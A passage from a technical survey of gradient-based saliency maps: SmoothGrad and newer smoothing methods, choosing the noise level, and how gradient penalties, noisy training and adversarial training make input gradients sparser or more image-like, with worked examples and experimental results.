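The other half of the trade-off is fidelity, which Ye and Farnia use to mean closeness to the plain gradient. Suppose the gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of distance. Noise moves an image with m pixel values by about σ√m, so the average differs from the plain gradient by at most Λσ√m. The bound applies to networks with smooth units but not to ReLU networks, which have no finite Λ.

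To test stability in practice, they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of 1,000,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' maps of the same test images. They also compared pretrained networks with different training recipes or architectures, including Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network more recent than ResNet50. For SmoothGrad, they averaged the gradients over 100 noisy copies of each image, with a noise σ of 15 per cent of the pixel range. They measured the overlap between two maps as the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in either top 500.

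| What differs between the two networks | Visual similarity: plain | Visual similarity: SmoothGrad | Overlap: plain | Overlap: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

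SmoothGrad raised the overlap in every row and roughly doubled it in most, but the maps are still far from stable. An overlap of 0.122 means the two networks share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57. Smoothing had mixed effects on other methods. For example, it slightly reduced the visual similarity of Grad-CAM maps between networks trained on different data, from 0.872 to 0.846.

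Ye and Farnia also measured the plain distance between maps, which fell steadily as σ rose. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because the distance also falls if both maps get fainter. The overlap avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking of the pixels.

The fidelity results are close to true by definition, because any procedure that changes the gradient moves it away from the plain gradient. As expected, the distance grew with σ. This distance resembles the explanation gap that Mehrpanah and colleagues measure, and whether it is a fault depends on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassified image needs fidelity, while someone using a network to learn about a disease needs stability across training sets.

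### Rankings that reverse

Together, differentiation and averaging multiply a wave of frequency k by

k·e^(−k²σ²/2).

This factor peaks at k = 1/σ, so σ determines which frequencies pass through the band-pass filter that Mehrpanah and colleagues described. The map weights frequencies around 10 most heavily when σ = 0.1, and frequencies around 100 when σ = 0.01.

Two settings of σ can therefore rank the same pixels in opposite orders. Take

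f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.02·sin(100x₂)

at the point (0, 0). The plain gradient is (1, 2), so x₂ looks twice as important as x₁. With σ = 0.02 the smoothed gradient is (1, 0.27), and x₁ looks nearly four times as important as x₂. Each ranking is right for its own neighbourhood. The order changes at a σ of about 0.012, and nothing in either map would warn a user of this.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove their version of the reversal for averages of squared gradients, which they treat as the same kind of filter. This treatment looks doubtful, because squared slopes are never negative and so cannot cancel. For sin(kx), the average of the squared slopes approaches k²/2 as σ grows, but their formula gives a limit of zero. Reversals can still happen with squared gradients, because a pixel whose slope is small at x but large a little further away will rise in the ranking as σ grows.

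### Newer ways of smoothing

**SmoothDiff** is designed to get the same average with much less computation. Inside a linear region, the gradient of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices and on-off switches, one per unit. The noise affects only the switches, so repeating the whole calculation 50 times wastes computation on weights that never change. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) split the expected gradient into expected values for the parts of the network and smooth only at the nonlinear units. They report a speedup of more than 100 times.

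In the two-pixel network, replacing the switch of h₂ with its average, 0.49 at σ = 0.1, gives the exact answer. In deeper networks, multiplying the averages is exact only if the switches in different layers are uncorrelated. For example, if two switches on a path turn on in the same half of the copies, the path is active in half of the copies, but the product of the two averages is a quarter. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes a related method that softens the switches with a formula instead of using random copies.

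**AdaptGrad** adjusts SmoothGrad's noise for each pixel so that few noisy values fall outside the valid range. With σ at 20 per cent of that range, Zhou and colleagues found that 12.6 per cent of noisy pixel values were darker than black or brighter than white, and they attribute much of the speckle in SmoothGrad's maps to these values. AdaptGrad sets each pixel's σ to about 0.45 times the distance to the nearer end of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, a light pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure white pixel gets no noise.

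As a result, a pixel's brightness determines how much smoothing it gets, though brightness has no obvious connection with how the network uses the pixel. Keeping each value in range also doesn't make the image realistic, since a photograph covered in in-range static is still far from the data manifold. Zhou and colleagues define the noise they want to remove as the chance of leaving the range, so AdaptGrad reduces it by construction. Their visual comparisons are better evidence that AdaptGrad maps look cleaner, but they don't show that the maps describe the network better.

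**MoreauGrad** replaces the average with an optimization. Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, define the Moreau envelope of f as

f_ρ(x) = min over x′ of [ f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖² / (2ρ) ].

The search is for an image x′ with a low class score, and the second term penalizes distance from x. The parameter ρ sets the strength of the penalty, as a parameter does in Tikhonov regularization. The gradient of the envelope is (x − x′)/ρ for the best x′. Where f is differentiable, this gradient, which MoreauGrad gives, exactly equals the original network's gradient at the nearby image x′.

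For the two-pixel network with ρ = 0.1, MoreauGrad gives (1.48, 1.52) at the first image and (1.53, 1.47) at the second. Both maps are very stable and rate the two pixels as about equally important. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 is also stable but rates x₁ as six to eight times as important as x₂. The methods differ because MoreauGrad's search moves towards lower scores and stops on the border between the two regions, while SmoothGrad's noise moves the input in all directions. Stability is therefore not enough to establish that a map is the right summary of the network.

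Zhang and Farnia prove stability only when ρ is small enough for how sharply the score bends downwards. A ReLU network can have downward kinks, so they suggest smoothing it with Gaussian noise first, which brings σ back as a second parameter. Another variant also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. This sets many entries of the map to exactly zero, which assumes that only a few pixels matter.

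**Entropy-regularized integrated gradients** works along a path. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, move from a black image to the actual one in 200 steps. At each step they divide the change in the output among the pixels, with weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = e^(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ e^(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. A small τ gives nearly all the credit to the largest gradients, and a large τ spreads it evenly. For the gradient (6, −3), the weight on x₁ is 0.9999 at τ = 3 and 0.71 at τ = 30. Since the weights are never negative, all pixels receive credit of the same sign at each step. The method cannot show that one pixel raised the score while another lowered it.

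For networks whose gradients change at a limited rate, they bound the change in the map by two terms. The first depends on the change in the network's output but not on τ. The second comes from the shifting weights and is proportional to 1/τ.

Myana and colleagues measured very large gains in stability, but some of the gain probably comes from scale. On a ResNet101, the largest change in their map under small random disturbances was 0.000086, compared with 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.69 for ordinary integrated gradients. Their map's weights sum to one over roughly 150,000 pixel values, so the weights and any changes in them are tiny. A measure that divides by the size of the map gives 1.07, 102 and 30 for the three methods, in the same order, on the same network, and 4.9, 12.5 and 20.6 on a vision transformer. Their method is still the most stable, but by a much smaller margin. They warn that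 low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful map.

*NoiseGrad* (2021) adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. The averaged gradient describes a family of similar networks, somewhat like the averages over retrained networks, but requires only one training run.

### Blurring the finished map

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels within one gradient map, so it needs only one gradient. The two methods remove different kinds of variation. For the linear network with random weights, SmoothGrad changes nothing, while blurring removes most of the static. If a network's output oscillates as the sum of all the pixel values changes, every entry of its gradient is the same, so blurring changes nothing, but SmoothGrad can remove the oscillation.

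*Saliency strikes back* traces much of the fine speckle to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, only the position of that value receives any gradient, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling in a ResNet50 with average-pooling, which passes gradient to every position, considerably reduced the fine detail in the gradients. An untrained ResNet50 with max-pooling had a similar pattern to the trained one, so this speckle seems to come from the architecture rather than from training.

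The group calls the pattern an artefact, though the gradient is still exact. A tiny change to any of the smaller values in a block does not affect the output. A larger change might make another value the largest, so averaging over noisy inputs can also fill in the checkerboard.

Their method, FORGrad, removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the map. The result has a meaning of its own. If P is the operation that removes fine detail, then for any change v to the image,

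v · P∇f = Pv · ∇f.

The filtered map therefore gives the correct slope for any change without fine detail, such as gradually brightening an ear, but not for changes to single pixels. It suits users who care about regions of an image but would mislead someone looking for a one-pixel watermark.

The group chooses the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method, by maximizing a score based on adding and removing pixels in training images. This adds almost no computation per map. But because the cut-off is tuned on this score, a better result on it mainly shows that the tuning worked, so the evidence for the filtered maps has to come from other tests.

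### Choosing σ without a noise level

A trained network has no measurement errors to set σ, so the choice needs some other justification.

People usually choose σ by whether the map looks good, which is unreliable. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best σ varied from image to image. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports that the best σ for handwritten digits was 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images, while on CIFAR-10 no σ produced a sharp map. Noise that strong hides the digit completely, so even a sharp map describes how the network responds to noise and can hardly depend on which digit was there.

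Choosing σ for stability alone leads to the same extreme, because more noise makes the maps of different images more alike. The most stable maps would give nearly the same explanation for every prediction.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ whose frequency band best matches the network's own spectrum, separately for each dataset, image or pixel. This keeps users from choosing σ because the map looks good. They say this σ is "optimal" only in the sense that it extracts the most information from the network, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. The rule also relies on their formula for squared gradients. They also propose averaging over many values of σ, which avoids choosing one but requires choosing how to weight them. Myana and colleagues have to choose τ in their method. Their theorem doesn't determine its value, so they tried values from 0.001 to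 1,000 and settled on about 3.

The purpose of the map might better justify the choice of noise level. If a camera adds noise of 2 brightness levels, averaging with σ = 2, far below the usual 25 to 51, shows how the network behaves over the photographs the camera could have taken of the same scene. Someone who wants to learn about the data from the network could use the spread between retrained networks' outputs as a rough noise level. That spread would not reflect any error that all the networks share, and the user would still need to assume something about how smooth the true relation is.

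SmoothGrad's noisy copies are far from the original image. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, the distance from a 224 × 224 colour image to a noisy copy is about 0.15·√150,528, or 58, and practically every copy lies between 57.5 and 58.7. Changing every pixel by 8 brightness levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, moves the image only about 12. So although SmoothGrad's bump is centred on the image, the gradients it averages come from grainy pictures in a thin shell far from it.

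A simple check is to count how many of the noisy copies the network still assigns to the original class. If many of them change class, the map mixes the reasons for the prediction with the network's behaviour on images it assigns to other classes. Computing the map at several values of σ would also show whether a conclusion such as "the network relies on the ear" holds for more than one of them. This takes little compute, especially with a method as fast as SmoothDiff.

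## Theory of training networks to have smaller input gradients

SmoothGrad changes the map without changing the network. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warned that if a network really is sensitive to background pixels, a smoothed map may hide this from the user. They suspected that the need for smoothing points to a fault in the networks themselves, and they trained networks to have smoother gradients. The plain gradient of such a network can serve as the map.

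The obvious way to train a network to have smaller input gradients is to penalize their size in the loss. Adversarial training and adding random noise to the training images both effectively add a similar penalty when the disturbances are small.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

The idea is older than deep learning. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on test data, and reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output. They therefore added a term to the loss that depends on the network's derivatives with respect to its input. For a classifier, Ross and Doshi-Velez write the new objective as

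L(x) + λ‖∇L(x)‖²,

where L(x) is the usual loss on the training example x, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ is the regularization parameter.

The method backpropagates twice, first to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and then to compute how the squared length of that gradient depends on the network's weights. This works for ReLU networks even though their second derivatives with respect to the pixels are zero almost everywhere, because the gradient still depends on the weights. In the two-pixel network, for instance, the entries of the gradient (1, 2) are the weights of h₁.

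The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while saliency maps usually show the gradient of a logit. With two classes, the length of the loss gradient is 1 − p times the length of the gradient of the logit difference, where p is the probability of the correct class. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the network more confident in the correct class, as well as by shrinking the gradient of the logit difference. For example, suppose the logit difference is w·x, where x is a single input value equal to 1. The loss gradient has size 0.27 when w = 1 but only about 0.0005 when w = 10, so the steeper network gets the smaller penalty.

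Ross and Doshi-Velez also describe a variant that measures the loss against a uniform guess over all classes instead of the correct answer. In the same example, the gradient of this loss has size 0.23 for w = 1 and 5.0 for w = 10, so the variant penalizes the steeper network more. Ordinary double backpropagation still gave them the most robust networks.

### Training on noisy inputs

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, connected gradient penalties with the common practice of adding random noise to the training inputs. Take a network with one output f(x) that should match a target y. Add noise z to the input, drawn separately for each input value with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small noise,

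f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + z·∇f(x) + ½ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Now insert this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single zᵢ average to zero, as do products of two different entries, while zᵢ² averages to σ². Up to terms of order σ², this leaves

E[(f(x + z) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is a gradient penalty of strength σ². The third depends on the curvature of f and can be negative, so Bishop considered the full expression unsuitable as a training objective. (Bishop's version of the third term has an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

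The third term is zero for a linear function. Bishop's main result is that it is also negligible at the best solution if the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough. Averaged over the targets that occur with input x, the factor f(x) − y becomes f(x) − E[y|x]. Without noise, the best function is exactly E[y|x], and noise changes it by an amount of order σ², so the third term is of order σ⁴. Individual targets can still scatter widely around f(x), since only their average matters. But if the network is too simple to fit E[y|x], or training stops early, f(x) − E[y|x] is not small and the third term remains.

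A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so it helps to have a version of the result that uses no derivatives at all. For noise of any size,

E[(f(x + z) − y)²] = (f_σ(x) − y)² + Var[f(x + z)],

where f_σ is the smoothed function whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates. Training on noise fits this smoothed function to the targets and penalizes the variance of the output across noisy copies. Bishop's third term comes from fitting f_σ instead of f, and the gradient penalty is an approximation to the variance.

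That approximation works only if the gradient hardly changes over a distance of σ. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x), a line with small ripples, has a slope of 11 at zero. With σ = 0.0001, the gradient penalty there is 0.00000121 and the true variance is 0.00000120. With σ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0121 but the variance is 0.00015, about 80 times smaller. So noise much wider than the ripples penalizes them far less than the gradient penalty for the same σ.

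For classifiers, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the corresponding penalty when training adds noise to the input and to every hidden layer. With two classes, the part that comes from the input noise is

½σ²·p(1 − p)·‖∇(f_A − f_B)‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99 per cent. Training with noise therefore restricts the gradient mostly at inputs where the network's prediction is uncertain, much as double backpropagation does.

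Camuto and colleagues also checked the size of the higher-order terms that the derivation neglects. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the penalty was larger than all these terms combined at every noise level they tried, both at the start of training and over the first 100 steps. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained with the penalty itself had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise. These networks used a smoother activation function than the ReLU, so the comparison doesn't test what happens at kinks.

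The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. *The Matching Principle* (2026) considers noise with any covariance matrix Σ, for which the penalty on a single output is ∇fᵀΣ∇f. If the noise only makes whole images brighter or darker, the penalty discourages sensitivity to brightness but does not constrain the gradient in other directions. Choosing the noise therefore means assuming which changes should not matter. The paper presents the penalty as an approximation of how much such changes will move the network's internal representation once the network is in use, and states that it has not proved the penalty to be an expansion of the training loss.

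### Adversarial training as a penalty

Suppose the attack in adversarial training adds a disturbance δ of size at most ε to the input x. For small ε, the loss at x + δ is about L(x) + δ·g, where g = ∇L(x), so the attacker's best choice is the allowed δ that makes δ·g largest.

If the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, the best attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, and

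max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε·Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ, the best attack points along the gradient and increases the loss by ε·√(Σᵢgᵢ²). For the gradient (6, −3) and ε = 0.01, this increase is 0.067, compared with 0.09 when the limit applies to each component of δ separately. In general, the loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value that δ·g can take when δ has size 1.

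A penalty on the sum of absolute values tends to make the gradient sparse, meaning that most entries are at or near zero. Reducing an entry from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.1, and so does reducing another entry from 0.1 to zero. With a sum of squares, the same changes lower the sum by 0.03 and 0.01, so a squared penalty does little to shrink entries that are already small.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested whether the linear approximation is good enough in practice. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or stronger multi-step attacks. After they put the penalty and attack strengths on a common scale, each attack and its matching penalty gave nearly the same accuracy, average gradient size and vulnerability. The multi-step attacks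 gave similar results, although they don't rely on a single linear step.

They measured vulnerability to changes of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range. The common limit of 8 brightness levels is about six times larger, so the loss can curve more within it, as it did when fast adversarial training collapsed.

### A theorem about sparsity

The linear approximation doesn't establish what the trained network will look like, since the penalty competes with the loss and with whatever else shapes training. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result about the networks that minimize a closely related objective. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The objective is

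average loss + ε·TV_ε(f) + λ·(weight decay).

TV_ε is a form of total variation, which measures how much a function goes up and down. For each training example, it takes the largest rise in the output (for class 0) or the largest fall (for class 1) within the attack limit ε, and divides it by ε. As ε shrinks, TV_ε approaches the average dual norm of the input gradient.

The objective matches adversarial training exactly in some cases. If the output stays between 0 and 1 and the loss is |f(x) − y|, then the worst loss on an example of class 0 is the highest output an allowed perturbation can produce, which is f(x) plus the largest increase a perturbation can cause. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the two objectives differ, but they produced similar networks in the paper's experiments.

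The theorem lets the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow while ε and λ shrink towards zero at proportional rates. The limits must not shrink too fast: log(n)^1.5/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) both have to approach zero. Then, with probability one, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that has the lowest achievable expected loss and, among all such functions, the smallest value of

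average dual norm of the gradient + α·(Barron norm).

The Barron norm of a function is the smallest weight decay penalty among all networks of this type, of any width, that can produce it, and α is the limit of λ/ε. When the attack's largest pixel change is limited, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a linear classifier w·x, the expression becomes Σ|wᵢ| + α‖w‖, a penalty that statisticians use to select a few relevant variables.

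Convergence here means that the average difference between the outputs goes to zero. We could not conclude anything about saliency maps from this alone, as the rippled line showed. But the weight decay limits the total amount of bending in a two-layer network, and with that limit the gradients converge as well.

Some of the assumptions are restrictive for images. The theorem needs data throughout the input domain, whereas photographs seem to occupy a thin surface. It concerns networks that minimize the objective almost perfectly, so it leaves out the training process. The required rates are also slow. With ε = n^(−1/3), which Lunk and colleagues suggest as one valid choice, log(n)^1.5/(ε√n) is about 5.9 for 50,000 examples and still 1.5 for a trillion.

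A more serious limitation is that the gradient term can only affect the choice among functions that tie for the lowest expected loss. With the loss |f(x) − y|, functions can tie where both classes are equally likely. With cross-entropy and data everywhere, at most one function reaches the lowest loss, the logarithm of the true odds between the classes. The theorem still holds in that case, but the gradient term has no effect on which function is chosen in the limit. The theorem therefore gives less direct support for sparsity in ordinary image classifiers than it may seem to. Those networks train with a fixed ε on data that leave most of the input space empty, and the penalty has much more influence on the learned function under those conditions.

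Lunk and colleagues illustrate the choice of limit with points in the plane. Inside a central square each label has a probability of 50 per cent, so the data don't determine where the boundary between the classes should cross it. Ordinary training gave a very wiggly boundary. Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each coordinate gave one that ran partly parallel to the axes, and a Euclidean limit gave a roughly diagonal one. The theory predicts the diagonal for the Euclidean limit because it is the shortest path between the corners that the boundary has to join. For the other limit, if the points are spread evenly, the gradient term penalizes a boundary by its horizontal plus its vertical extent. This sum is the same for a staircase and a diagonal, so the axis-parallel boundary is consistent with the theory but not favoured over the diagonal.

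### Measuring the sparsity

The experiments on images fall well outside the theorem's assumptions. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different attack limits, using five random seeds for each, and examined ResNet50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. On both datasets, the input gradients of networks trained with larger limits had a smaller sum of absolute entries and more entries below fixed thresholds. Even small limits had a clear effect on the gradients while barely affecting accuracy on clean images.

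Counting entries below a threshold can mislead, because shrinking the whole gradient raises the count without changing the map's pattern. They therefore also computed the Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. For a gradient g with d entries it is

(√d − Σ|gᵢ|/‖g‖) / (√d − 1).

The sparsity measure is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. On both datasets, it rose with the attack limit. In two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total variation objective.

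The maps of these two-layer networks did become sparser, up from a Hoyer sparsity of 0.12, but they are no sparser than a CIFAR-10 map of pure Gaussian noise, which scores about 0.21. In the ImageNet network whose gradient values were plotted, most entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

The strongest support for the theory comes from training against Euclidean attacks. This also made the networks more robust and changed the sum of absolute entries, but the Hoyer sparsity barely changed, falling slightly as the limit grew. Changing the weight decay also had very little effect. One would expect this if the sparsity comes from the shape of the attack limit and not from robustness in general.

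Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found, by contrast, that penalties on the sum of the gradient's absolute entries and on its Euclidean length worked almost interchangeably in their networks, and that the average ratio between the two quantities was the same for every training method. The Hoyer sparsity depends only on that ratio, so it should hardly have changed. The results might conflict because they measured loss gradients, or because their networks were smaller and had no skip connections, but neither group tested these explanations.

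The theory also doesn't explain one of Lunk and colleagues' observations. For more than two classes, they expect the penalty to act on the gradient of each class's logit only at images of that class. But on a photograph of a hummingbird, the adversarially trained networks' maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser than an ordinary network's.

### Why a robust network's gradient can resemble the image

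Sparsity doesn't explain why the gradients of robust networks often show recognizable objects. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x. The shortest Euclidean distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖.

Since w is also the gradient, this distance equals the length of the image times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call this the alignment. For this classifier, being hard to fool at x is therefore the same as having a gradient that resembles x.

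The result is less general than it sounds, because a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image and can't resemble all of them. A deep network can have a different gradient at each image, but its biases, the constants added inside its units, complicate the relation. For a ReLU network, the logit splits exactly into

f(x) = x·∇f(x) + β(x),

where β(x) collects the contributions of the biases. If there are no biases, the alignment of the gradient of the difference between two logits equals the distance to the boundary between those classes, as estimated from the network's linear approximation at x. With biases, the two can differ.

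In the two-pixel network, the alignment is 0.72 at the first image and 0.32 at the second, while the estimated distances to the boundary are 0.27 and 0.10. Both quantities are smaller at the second image, but the alignment is far from equal to the distance at either image. The constant logit of B and the −0.52 inside h₂ both count as biases here.

To test how far the relation holds in practice, Etmann and colleagues used double backpropagation at different strengths to train 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tune ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. On both datasets, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment, although the alignment levelled off on MNIST.

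Within a single network, images that were harder to attack also had better-aligned gradients on MNIST, but ImageNet showed no visible correlation in any of the networks. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear, which strengthened the relation between robustness and alignment as robustness rose. In their upper bound on the estimated distance to the boundary, the share due to alignment grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. The MNIST networks started close to the linear case and moved away from it because their bias terms grew.

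The ImageNet trend is weak evidence that gradients come to look like photographs. Alignment ignores the sign of the product x·∇f, and the median of the signed version was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The rise in median alignment therefore reflects a wider spread in both directions. Etmann and colleagues also point out that alignment depends on how the image is represented. Shifting all pixel values by a constant changes it, and gradient entries in black regions, where the pixel values are zero, add nothing to the product.

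High alignment between the input gradient and the image would not make the gradient map informative. A perfectly aligned gradient would be a copy of the photograph, including the background, so it would not show which part of the photograph the classifier used.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give an explanation that doesn't require the gradient to resemble the particular image. They split random noise, with variance σ² in each direction, into a part along the data manifold and a part off it. When the noise is small, the average squared change in the output is σ² times the squared length of the gradient, and the change from the off-manifold part is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold component. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the gradient's squared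 length that points off the manifold.

So a network that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold. This theorem is close to a restatement, but it turns a question about how maps look into one about robustness. In the example of data on a line, the direction off the line accounted for 99.99 per cent of the squared length of g's gradient, (1, 100), and none of f's, (1, 0).

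Ordinary penalties treat all directions equally, so it isn't obvious why they should mainly remove the off-manifold part. Srinivas and colleagues argue that only the part along the manifold is useful for fitting the data. A linear model makes this concrete. Suppose the data vary with variance v along some direction, the correct slope in that direction is s, and training minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared gradient. The error from a slope w is v(w − s)², and the best slope is

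w = s·v / (v + λ).

With λ = 0.01, training keeps 99 per cent of the correct slope where v = 1 and none where v = 0. With λ = 1, it keeps only half where v = 1, which makes predictions less accurate. Training also suppresses genuine cues that vary little. For a cue with v = 0.0001, even λ = 0.01 removes 99 per cent of the slope.

Srinivas and colleagues then compare robust networks with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class and so makes the best possible predictions. Write p(x|i) for the density of images of class i. The gradient of this classifier's log-probability for class i is

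∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x)·∇log p(x|j).

If the background has the same distribution in every class, it contributes equally to each of these gradients, and its contribution cancels because the weights p(j|x) sum to one. The optimal classifier's gradient then covers only the parts of the image that carry information about the class, which the paper calls the signal. The paper hypothesizes that people find a gradient clear when it lies on this signal part of the manifold.

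The argument depends on how the classifier is defined away from real images. If the data lie exactly on a thin surface, or manifold, the densities are zero elsewhere and the optimal classifier is undefined there. Srinivas and colleagues add a little noise to the data so that the densities exist everywhere, and their proof treats the resulting gradients as lying along the manifold by definition. The optimal classifier's behaviour off the manifold is therefore partly an assumption. In datasets where backgrounds correlate with classes, the background is also part of the signal, so even the optimal classifier's gradient may be nonzero there.

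The main experiments used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, random noise or Euclidean adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder that compresses images to 128 numbers was used to estimate the manifold around each image. Networks with little or no regularization were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger regularization at first reduced only the sensitivity to off-manifold noise. Beyond some point, sensitivity to on-manifold noise also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. All three methods followed this pattern, as the linear model would suggest.

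They rated the gradients by comparing them with the estimate of ∇log p(x) from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The similarity rose with regularization, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. It also rose on ImageNet, and the later decline also appeared on a version of ImageNet with smaller images, where they trained excessively robust networks as well.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret because its main results use the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. Subtracting the average logit from every logit would make this sum zero without changing any prediction, so the comparison used the part of the gradients that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. The paper reports that single-class gradients gave qualitatively the same result, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on this choice. But the main results also show that a gradient can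 resemble natural images without describing how the network decides.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal hypothesis more directly in a smaller experiment. They placed the letter "A", which carried no information about the label, above or below each MNIST digit. An ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks.

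### Each penalty picks a different gradient

The bank's manipulated loan score shows what these penalties do about gradients that the data leave undetermined. Since taxes are always 40 per cent of income, any two slopes for income and taxes give every applicant the same score as long as

(slope for income) + 0.4·(slope for taxes) = 0.1.

Training to fit the scores with a very weak penalty gives the pair with the smallest penalty among those that fit. The slope for gender is 0.9 in every case.

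| Added to the training | Slope for income | Slope for taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the bank's edited score) | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Penalty on the squared gradient, or equal noise on all features | 0.086 | 0.034 |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute entries | 0.1 | 0 |
| Noise on taxes only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Noise on income only | 0 | 0.25 |

Any of the penalties makes the discrimination visible again by removing the huge slopes that hid it. But different penalties give different answers about whether the score depends on income, taxes or both, and the applicants' data can't determine which is right. The answer comes from the assumption that the penalty adds, as in Tikhonov regularization of a noisy curve.

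The effect of the penalty also depends on the units of the inputs. If the bank recorded taxes in a unit ten times smaller, the numbers would be ten times larger, and the penalty on absolute entries would put all the weight on taxes. Pixels share a common scale, so this is less of a problem for images, though rescaling the colour channels separately would have a similar effect.

Adversarial training and double backpropagation also leave the gradient of a single logit partly unconstrained. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient, but it changes neither the adversarial loss nor the double backpropagation penalty, since both depend only on the probabilities. Only something that acts on the weights themselves, such as weight decay, restricts this shared function. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers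 resist arbitrary manipulation because the adversarial loss depends directly on them, which is right for the loss gradient but not for the gradient of a single logit.

In deep networks, training also evaluates the penalty only at or near the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the average size of the loss gradient fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Gradients used to explain predictions on new images may therefore be larger than those on the training images.

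## Experiments on networks trained for robustness or smoothness

In theory, gradient penalties, noisy training inputs and adversarial training should all shrink the parts of the input gradient that the training data do not determine. Experiments mostly confirm that the resulting gradient maps look cleaner. The loss of accuracy varies widely, and it is less clear whether the cleaner maps explain the network people originally wanted to understand.

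### Gradients that draw the class

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on three sets of digit and letter images, with and without a double backpropagation penalty. For each dataset, they chose the penalty strength that made the network most resistant to attacks built on other networks, as long as it kept at least 97 per cent of its ordinary accuracy. The gradients of the penalized networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, though they make no quantitative claim about this.

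A smoothed map can hide real sensitivity. SmoothGrad may darken background pixels in the map while the network stays just as easy to fool. A gradient penalty addresses this problem by reducing the network's sensitivity itself.

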